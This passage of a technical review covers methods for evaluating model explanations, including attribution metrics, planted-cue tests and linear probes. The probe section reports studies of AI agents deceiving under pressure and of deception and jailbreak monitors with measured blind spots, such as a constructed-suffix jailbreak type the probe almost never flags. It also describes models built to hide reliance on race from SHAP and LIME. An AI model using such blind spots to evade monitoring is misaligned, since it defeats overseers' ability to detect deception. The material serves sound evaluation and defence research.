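Different metrics often scored the same maps inconsistently. Across images, scores on the correlation measure and on AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first had a correlation of 0.34 for sensitivity analysis, 0.11 for gradient-times-input and 0.00 for SHAP. The two directions of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP, even though a good map should score high in one direction and low in the other. This is probably because some images are fragile, so the classifier's confidence collapses whichever pixels are removed. AOPC scores for different methods also tended to rise and fall together from image to image, which fits this explanation.

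A high AOPC for one map may therefore reflect the image more than the map. Comparing the map with random removal on the same image helps separate the two. Tomsett and colleagues computed such a baseline from 100 random pixel orders, and an auditor could do the same for a single file with little effort.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present their results as an illustration that these metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding. They advise anyone who uses a metric to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

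### Later tests of reliability

Two later studies applied the same statistic to other models, with mixed results. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) tested 12 explanation methods and eight metrics on five image collections, including birds, cars and human embryos, using a larger type of network. Alpha varied widely with the metric. On photographs of cars, it was 0.07 for a metric that hides the regions marked as important and 0.61 for one that hides the rest of the picture. The low values were therefore not limited to small pictures or to one small network.

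Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, obtained much higher values of alpha with a different kind of metric. They combined four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained. A good map should place its positive relevance on those two, so the score is the share that falls there. With ResNet50, a 50-layer network, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for 10,000 mosaics drawn from the thousand classes of ImageNet. With VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

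So reliable rankings are possible. But a mosaic score is of limited use for judging one map of an ordinary photograph, because it describes how the method behaves on pictures that the researchers assembled. Fresz and colleagues also note that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the right photograph. Their metrics still disagreed on how to rank the methods, and each metric gave some mosaics nearly perfect scores and others scores close to the bottom of the scale.

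### Inputs unlike the training data

All five criteria use the model's score for an input with something missing. Most models have no way to represent a missing feature, so the evaluator must replace it with something, such as a grey pixel, a zero or a gap in the sentence. The result is often unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with 100 grey dots or a loan file that lists zero credit cards but still shows a balance owed on them. Training doesn't ensure that the model responds sensibly to such inputs.

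The score can then fall because the model lost information it was using or because the altered input is unusual, and the formulas measure only the combined effect. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its face. A correct map marks the face, which the evaluator covers with one smooth patch. A wrong map marks scattered pixels in the background, and replacing them covers the picture in speckles. If speckles happen to disrupt this network badly, the wrong map gets the better score, and the evaluator can't detect this from one image's score alone.

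The effect can be large. When Gomez and Mouchère altered bird photographs in the ways that common metrics do, their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.1%. A classifier that had also trained on altered photographs reached 57.2% on them. The altered photographs therefore still contained information that the first classifier had missed, so a good part of its loss in accuracy probably came from unfamiliarity. Hooker and colleagues found a more extreme version of this effect when they deleted 90% of the pixels at random.

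Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, isolated the effect by setting a network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and outputs the most common of those colours. One version ignores any colour it wasn't designed for, and the other reacts to such colours unpredictably, as a trained network might. The researchers ranked attribution methods by three common removal-based metrics and compared each ranking with the true one.

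| Metric | Rank correlation with the truth, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation with the truth, unpredictable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds pixels in order of importance) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes them in that order) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares summed attributions with changes in the output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three metrics got worse, and insertion became useless. These figures are for rankings of methods, which average over many images. A score for one image is probably at least as vulnerable, because no averaging smooths out an odd reaction. The metrics were also far from perfect even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours.

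### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to alter the input less. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and Zhao and Aletras delete a random part of each list instead of the whole word. More important words lose more of their numbers in their version of comprehensiveness and keep more in their version of sufficiency. The procedure resembles dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, so the altered inputs should differ less from what the model was trained on.

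A test of the idea used four text datasets and five attribution methods. For each text, it checked whether the metric gave the method's attribution a better score than random numbers. Ordinary comprehensiveness did so 39.4% of the time, and the softer version 52.9%. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%.

The improvement is real, but the scores are worryingly low for judging a single explanation. Random guessing would score 50% if ties are rare. Either these metrics barely separate real attributions from noise on a single text, or the attributions were often no better than noise. The test can't show which, because it is built on the assumption that the real attribution is more faithful.

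Another approach is to replace the removed part with something natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes this for language models, using altered texts that remain similar to what the model normally receives. But the replacement adds information of its own, which affects the explanation's score. Changing "wonderful" to "terrible", for example, will lower the rating more than changing it to "decent". The evaluator therefore has to justify the choice of replacement.

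*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the ordinary deletions, then corrects the result using an estimate of how normal each altered image looks. The explanation's score therefore depends on a second model's estimate, which may be wrong for an unusual image.

The model can also learn to handle missing parts. ROAR does this by retraining, but only in a new model, a drawback that *EvalAttAI* (2023) also points out. Gomez and Mouchère instead train the classifier on altered images from the start and explain that classifier. They also used a training objective that discourages overconfidence. With both changes, alpha rose by about 0.07 on average, but on the car photographs it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

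*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in words hidden by a special symbol. An evaluator can therefore use the same symbol to remove a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Under the paper's formal condition, an attribution is faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of change that the attribution describes.

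This is probably the cleanest solution, but it has to be in place before anyone needs an explanation, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot add it. It also doesn't settle what an attribution should measure. Steerling-8B's attribution for a word is the change in the output when only that word is removed. For the film review, this rule would give both "wonderful" and "superb" a value of 0, even though together they account for most of the score.

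### Faulty metrics or different claims

The criteria may disagree because they are all meant to measure the same thing and some do it badly. Or they may test different claims, in which case an explanation can deserve a good score on one criterion and a bad score on another.

The film-review model shows that the second reading must be right in some cases. Its formula gives the correct score for every combination of words, so strange inputs and noise can't explain why sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about "wonderful". The word is a good explanation if the test is whether it can produce most of the score alone, but a bad one if the test is whether the score depended on it. More careful measurement would not change either result.

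Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is the main source of disagreement between the criteria they analyse. They show that their scheme exactly reproduces how each criterion ranks explanations, so the criteria differ in the quantity they define, not in how accurately they compute it. In their view, an evaluator must choose which quantity to measure based on the purpose of the explanation.

This is convincing as an account of the definitions, but it doesn't follow that the disagreements in experiments have the same source. Two experiments show faults in measurement. Tomsett and colleagues did not intend to test a different claim when they switched from average to random colours, but the scores still changed. Zhang and colleagues kept the metrics the same and made the network react badly to unfamiliar colours, and the scores moved away from the known truth.

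Whatever replaces a removed feature can be part of the claim or only part of how the claim is measured, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with an approved applicant is part of what a loan notice means, so changing the reference applicant changes the claim. With a photograph, hardly anyone wants to know why the classifier preferred it to the same picture with grey dots. The dots are only used to make the measurement, which is faulty if their colour affects the result.

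The edge detector's success partly reflects correct rankings and partly the design of the test. Removing the least relevant pixels first tests whether the lowest-ranked pixels really are unimportant. Large plain areas often are, so an edge map can be right about them by luck, without using the network at all. A worthless method can therefore produce a correct explanation of a particular image, just as a good method can produce a wrong one. But the replacement colour also distorts the comparison between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. Tomsett and colleagues point out that painting over an edge with the average colour leaves the edge visible, so removing the most relevant pixels understates how much the edges mattered.

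An evaluator can partly separate the two sources by first deciding what the explanation claims, then varying only the details that the claim leaves open, such as the replacement colour or the number of pixels removed. If the result changes, the score is unreliable for that explanation. If the result holds steady but a criterion for a different claim gives a different answer, both answers may be right.

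Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is good advice as long as nobody averages the results. For the film review, averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness would hide the most useful finding about "wonderful": the word contributes 0.6 points on its own, but deleting it doesn't lower the score. Together, these results show that another word in the review has the same effect.

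## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

In the film-review example, we could tell which explanations were right because we knew the formula. Researchers get the same advantage with neural networks by generating data from their own formula or by altering a natural dataset so that any accurate model must rely on a feature they planted.

When a known formula generates the labels, it also gives an exact correct attribution for every input. In one test, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates records with 20 features, of which only the first five affect the label, through weighted sums. The correct share for one of these five is the size of its weight times its distance from the average, divided by the total of these products for all five. These shares are correct for the data, but the network that the paper trains and explains may have learned a slightly different rule. The paper scores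 attributions only on records that the network classifies correctly, about 921 in 1,000, which limits this mismatch but doesn't rule it out.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two kinds of ground truth, the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns the second kind, even when the model relies on features it shouldn't.

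Human markings of the evidence in a text cannot replace either kind, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. Sarpong and Commey describe a benchmark that uses such markings. Attribution methods that scored well on other metrics often missed the marked words, but this could mean either that the methods failed or that the models used different evidence.

### Planting a feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital that doesn't, so a model can predict cancer from the timestamp. To test whether saliency maps would reveal this, they built models that had to rely on such a mark.

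They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and took two species at a time. They then replaced the true labels with random ones, so that nothing in a photograph could predict its label. They altered every photograph labelled positive and left the negative ones alone. The alteration was a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. They then trained a network on these photographs. A network that ignored the alteration could only guess, and the chance of guessing 95% of 200 test labels correctly is less than 1 in 10^40.

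The random labels are essential. An earlier test used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, on the assumption that the model used the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those photographs and found that it was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal, so the background could not be assumed to be the right answer.

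To score a map, they computed the share of the attribution that falls in the altered region R:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in R / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels,

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. The region includes every place where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered photographs, because a model can legitimately base a negative answer on a missing watermark. For an accurate network, the share should be close to 100%. A random map would get a share equal to the region's size.

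Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. That is clearly better than random, but nearly a third of the attribution still fell on pixels that could hardly have helped. The results also depended on the type of alteration. Maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map for a negative answer was more likely to mislead. SHAP also assigned more attribution to larger watermarks than to smaller ones, even though people most need help finding the marks that are hard to see.

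Zhou and colleagues averaged these shares over the test photographs in each class. These averages show how much networks differ, but not how often the map for a single photograph is badly wrong.

A second experiment does report a spread over training runs. It used beer reviews with random labels and tested attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text and which people often read as attributions. Only the articles ("a" or "the") in the first half of each review predicted the label. In the first run, all the attention went to these words. They made up 4.1% of the words and, over 11 runs, received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The same method therefore explained one model well and another poorly, and accuracy didn't reveal the difference because every model was more than 97% accurate.

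### A cue that nobody suspects

Someone who already suspects that the model relies on the timestamp can test this without a saliency map, by adding the timestamp to some images and counting how many predictions change. Explanations are most needed when nobody knows what to look for, as is usually the case for an auditor.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class. They called a model "spurious" if, when they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes, it reassigned more than 85% of them to the class with the cue. They called a model "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue.

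Similarity between maps was measured on a visual index where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. When a spurious model was given a tagged hand X-ray, the maps from four attribution methods had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the correct map, which marks only the tag. So the methods do find a visible cue if the user supplies an image that contains it, although even then they had trouble with the blur.

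The maps also gave false positives. For normal models, which ignored the tag, the similarity to that same map was still 0.46 to 0.61. On dog photographs, one method's maps matched it slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. Yang (2019) had already found in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that don't matter.

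Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for spurious models.

| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
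| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious. Those who saw heat maps without a warning gave normal models a median of 4, so the maps seem to have carried some information. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the spurious models.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measures. In their test of the measure for unknown cues, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.996 and ideal ones 0.991, so the measure barely distinguished them. They proposed training a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of heat maps from models not used in its training, depending on the cue.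 For pictures of the planted class without the cue, it was right for at least 84%.

Heat maps can therefore contain evidence of a hidden cue that people often fail to see. But the classifier was trained on 70 spurious and 70 normal models, and the spurious ones all relied on that cue, so an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't train such a classifier. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead link a prediction to regions of particular training images. Their method requires the training data, but they report that it exposes planted patches that ordinary attribution misses.

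### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

A rejected applicant may read a positive attribution for income as a sign that more income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large class of methods.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or one reference input. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input.

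Suppose two models each score applicants using one feature, income in thousands of dollars. The reference applicant earns 30 and the actual applicant earns 50. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at 30 to 2 at 50 and keeps rising. Model B's score rises from 0 at 30 to 3 at 45, then falls to 2 at 50 and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 2 for income in both models, because both scores increase by 2 between the two applicants. But earning more would increase the actual applicant's score under model A and decrease it under model B.

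Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this in their proof. They fix any behaviour near the input, then change the model's behaviour further away until the attribution takes any value they like. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can then have the same attribution, so no rule based on the attribution can tell them apart. The proof requires some baseline data outside that neighbourhood and a class of models that includes the changed versions. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition because the construction only needs functions made of a few straight pieces.

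Formally, the user tests one hypothesis about local behaviour, such as "the score rises with income", against an alternative. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can do better than this trade-off.

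This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at x = 1 for between 25% and 50% of them. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and shifted single features by up to 10% of their range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods based on the slope at the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around it, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images every method was close to random guessing, though predicting the effect of changing a single pixel is a severe test.

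As in the loan example, the attribution of 2 for income is correct but shouldn't be read as advice.

The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the attribution does reveal local behaviour. The slope at the input also reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. A user can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations to test whether a model's output moves by more than 1% when ten features change by up to 5%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steep the model can be. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, but by the same formula five are enough for one feature, so anyone who can run the model can answer an applicant's question about income alone with little computation.

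Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether one explanation gives us substantial information about the model beyond its prediction. They count an explanation as informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than those consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, even an exact slope is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but it becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP values are likewise uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

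They conclude that a developer should disclose such properties along with the explanation, or show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. This standard is demanding, since a slope accurately describes the effect of very small changes. But an auditor usually wants to know about larger changes, and a single slope isn't enough to establish their effect without this additional information.

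### Checking an attribution against its own model

When software engineers don't know a program's correct output, they often use metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold between outputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this to attributions. Its main relation is that shifting the feature with the highest attribution should change the prediction more than shifting the lowest-ranked feature by the same amount. Each test checks one explanation of one input.

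They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices (8 features) and red wine ratings (11 features). They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best model's, 16 for houses and 27 for wine, and tested 50 inputs. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature changes the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
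| Effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |

Random attributions would fail the first relation about half the time, so both methods do better than chance on both datasets. But SHAP explanations still fail it about one time in four for wine ratings, compared with one in 17 for house prices. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the wine's correlated chemical properties make ranking harder. This relation also compares only the two ends of the list. Over all features, the average rank correlation between SHAP attributions and effects was 0.63 for houses and 0.29 for wine.

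A violation doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. SHAP compares an input with a whole baseline, so by Bilodeau and colleagues' argument it needn't predict the effect of a small shift. Spieker and colleagues treat violations as a reason to look closer, and warn that the results depend on the size of the shift. Still, an auditor can run the first check on a single file with three calls to the model. If the check fails, the auditor shouldn't rely on the ranking to show what the model is sensitive to at that input.

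### Whether an ideal explanation is the right standard

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) rejects comparing explanations with an ideal one. One common benchmark treats a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. If the model assesses applicants, they should then all get the same explanation, although different facts may have decided their cases. Many scores also compare only ranks or signs, so an explanation that ranks the first of two features higher gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed ideal hides differences between models that make similar predictions for different reasons.

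They also distrust tests that alter the input, because a model may behave differently on unrealistic data. Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features named as important predict the model's output. It finds the real records that most resemble the input on those features alone, then checks whether the model's outputs for them match the output being explained. For one diabetes prediction, using five such records, SHAP's explanation scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients' 0.8, LIME's 0.6 and a plain gradient's 0.4.

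Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that use race or sex to make decisions about real records but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate. This difference makes SHAP and LIME attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. AXE gave true explanations a higher average score than false ones in all ten comparisons. Two metrics based on altering the input failed to do so in half of their 20 comparisons.

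This is good evidence that AXE resists that trick, but the comparisons use averages over many explanations. For one model trained on criminal records, true explanations averaged 0.992 and false ones 0.739, so many of the false explanations must have scored well individually. AXE also shares a weakness with the scores that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed. If postcode closely tracks race, an explanation that attributes the prediction to postcode will score well even if the model uses only race.

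Rawal and colleagues' own experiment depends on a known answer, because they knew which feature their models used. They object to ideal attributions that ignore the input or the model. The formula in *AGOP-IxG* gives a different answer for each input but the same answer for every network trained on the data, so it avoids only the first objection. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid both, because they define the right answer as a region of each image and apply it only to networks so accurate that they must be using that region.

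### From planted cases to natural ones

Planted tests are easier than natural cases in one respect, because the model relies almost entirely on a single cue. To make their test more natural, Zhou and colleagues kept the original labels with a probability r of up to 1, so that the model could also use the bird itself. The planted feature should then get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% when r is 0.8, under the rules that define Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. The credit SHAP assigned to a watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but the credit it assigned to the other alterations showed no such trend.

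Natural features are also correlated in ways that many planted tests leave out. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) discusses suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help a model cancel noise. For example, the background of a photograph can reveal the lighting, and a model can use this to correct the colours of the object. Attribution methods tend to mark such features as important. This is an error if the explanation is about what determines the label, but it may be correct if the explanation is about what the model uses. This ambiguity doesn't arise in tests where the planted cue is unrelated to every other feature.

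Failure on planted cases is therefore more informative than success. If a method misses a blur on which a model wholly depends, an auditor has little reason to trust it with a subtler cue. Success in finding watermarks does not establish that the method will find other cues. Even between two ordinary tabular datasets, the failure rate in the metamorphic tests rose from 6% to as much as 26%.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, its developers train models that are certain to use known features and check that the chosen method highlights them. If the planted features resemble the ones an auditor worries about, and the data are the same, the method's success rate comes from a much closer reference class than a published benchmark does. The rate is still measured on models other than the one under audit, and an auditor without the training data would have to ask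 the developer to run the test.

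## Reading one activation with a probe

Probes are easier to check than attributions in one respect. Researchers choose the property in advance and test the probe on inputs where they know whether the property holds, so they can mark each test reading right or wrong. It is harder to work out what those results imply for one new activation.

### From an activation to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

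z = w·h + b.

It then converts z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a probe for false statements reads an activation with only three numbers: 1.5, 0.4 and 0.8. If the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant is −1, then z = 3 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 2, and p is about 0.88. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Training adjusts the weights to bring p close to 1 on activations from false statements and close to 0 on the rest, usually with a penalty for large weights so that the probe doesn't just memorise the examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a simpler version, in which the weights are the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

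A probe scores each word or word fragment separately, so a single answer gets many scores. Some researchers average them and others take the highest. Averaging can hide a brief lie in a long answer, while taking the highest score can cause a false alarm over one odd word.

### A high AUROC with few detections

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is based on comparing pairs of cases, but an auditor has one case and must compare its score with a threshold.

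*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure. A language model compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had seen and done, and its verdicts served as labels. The researchers then fed the transcripts to a different model and trained a probe on that model's activations.

For false claims, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive transcripts and 295 others. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only seven of the 37. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Deceptive transcripts scored higher than nearly all honest material, but a small share of honest material scored even higher, which hardly affects the AUROC.

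The activations came from the model that read the transcript, not from the agent that wrote it. A high score is therefore evidence that the transcript contains a false claim, but it can't show what the agent knew.

### How many alarms are right

The probability that an alarm is right also depends on how common the property is. Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 answers the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%.

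If one answer in ten is deceptive, the probe flags 9,500 of the 10,000 deceptive answers and 900 of the 90,000 honest ones, so about 91% of the alarms are right. In general, if π is the share of deceptive answers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

An auditor who picks transcripts at random may be in the first situation, while one who opens a transcript after a well-founded complaint may be closer to the second. The same probe alarm deserves very different amounts of trust in the two situations.

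The absence of an alarm is also informative. When one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, only five of the 98,906 unflagged answers are deceptive, so the chance that an answer is deceptive falls from 0.1% to about 0.005% if it isn't flagged. But this depends on the 95% detection rate, which may not hold for a new kind of deception.

False-alarm rates also depend on whether they are measured per turn or per transcript. *AgentDecept* reports them per turn, and its transcripts average 16 turns. At 1% per turn, about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain a false alarm if the turns were independent.

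### Ranking cases and giving a probability

An auditor can read a probe output of 0.95 as a probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of cases with that output are positive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every output would turn the 0.95 into 0.475 but leave the AUROC unchanged.

Balanced training data are a common source of bad calibration. If half the training examples are deceptive, an output of 0.95 from a well-fitted probe means odds of 19 to 1 that an answer is deceptive, provided half the answers being audited are deceptive too. If only one in ten is deceptive, the auditor has to multiply those odds by 1/9, which gives a probability of about 68%. If one in 1,000 is deceptive, the factor is 1/999 and the probability is about 2%. This correction assumes that deceptive and honest answers each look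 the way they did in training.

Updating the model can also worsen a probe's calibration. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that predict the errors of a model for images and text. Further training of the model mostly shifted each probe's scores up or down together, which preserved their order but made the probabilities wrong.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a probe to predict when a robot will fail, and calibration to set a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is right. If the data can't support the requested error rates, the method gives no guarantee. The bound makes a single alarm much easier to interpret on the kinds of task in the calibration data. On other tasks, the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold, and only experimental results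 support the bound.

### Errors on new kinds of text

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. They set its threshold so that it would trigger on about 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. It triggered on 12% to 26% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model and the source of the prompts.

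With Llama-2, the probe detected 95% of jailbreaks on average across 12 types, but its false-alarm rate on one set of real prompts was 20%. If one prompt in ten were a jailbreak, 68% of alarms would be correct at the intended false-alarm rate, but only 35% at the actual one. Resetting the threshold using real prompts lowered the false-alarm rate to 4% and would make 66% of alarms correct, but the probe then detected only 70.5% of jailbreaks.

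This average includes types that the probe missed almost completely. One type adds a specially constructed string to the end of a harmful request. The probe's AUROC on this type was 0.882, but at the new threshold the probe detected only 0.2% of these prompts. A much simpler check, which only measures how unusual the text is, detected all of them. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a prompt with such an ending is harmless, even though the probe works reasonably well on most other types.

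The rate can also fall. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of positions in a general text collection would exceed it. The share was 3.8% for answers full of numbers and 12.7% for chat instructions. An auditor who knows only the original 10% can't tell whether the rate will rise or fall on new text.

### Whether the activation contains the information

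Error rates alone don't show what a reading of "deceptive" means. An auditor might conclude that the activation contains information about deception, that this information affected the answer, or that the probe responds to deception itself rather than to something that often accompanies it. Each conclusion needs a different test.

A flexible probe can learn almost any labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this, using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

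A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real tags but also 92.8% accurate on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags was therefore much weaker evidence that the activations encoded parts of speech in an accessible form.

Control tasks are based on the assumption that activations contain no information about the random tags. But each tag depends on a word, and the word can usually be identified from its activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that a control task would rank its own method as the least selective, which conflicts with the results of its other tests.

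Researchers still use control tasks, now often to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' success, though it may still account for any single reading.

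### Whether the model uses it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed information from a model's activations to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe on activations from BERT, another early language model, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do little better than guess the most common label. Finally, they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured how well it predicted words.

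A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information from the model's activations barely changed its word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut that accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so much of the damage came from losing this particular information. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal on word prediction.

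*Decodability is Not Causality* applies a similar test to a truth probe, on a model instructed to answer falsely. It uses dictionary learning to break the probe's direction into features, then ranks features by how closely they align with the probe and by how much a small change to each affects the model's answer. Only two features appear in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed the model's true-or-false answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

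Even the most effective of these removals left the answer unchanged for 73% of statements. For most individual readings, the test therefore gave no evidence that the answer depended on what the probe detected. An auditor with access to the model can run such a test on one activation by deleting the probe's direction, letting the model continue, and comparing the result with the effect of deleting random directions. If the answer changes only when the probe's direction is deleted, that is good evidence that the model used the information in this case. If the answer never changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

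A deception monitor can raise correct alarms without passing this test, because its score only needs to correlate reliably with deception. The test matters when an auditor wants to cite the probe's reading as a reason for the model's output.

### Whether the label is right

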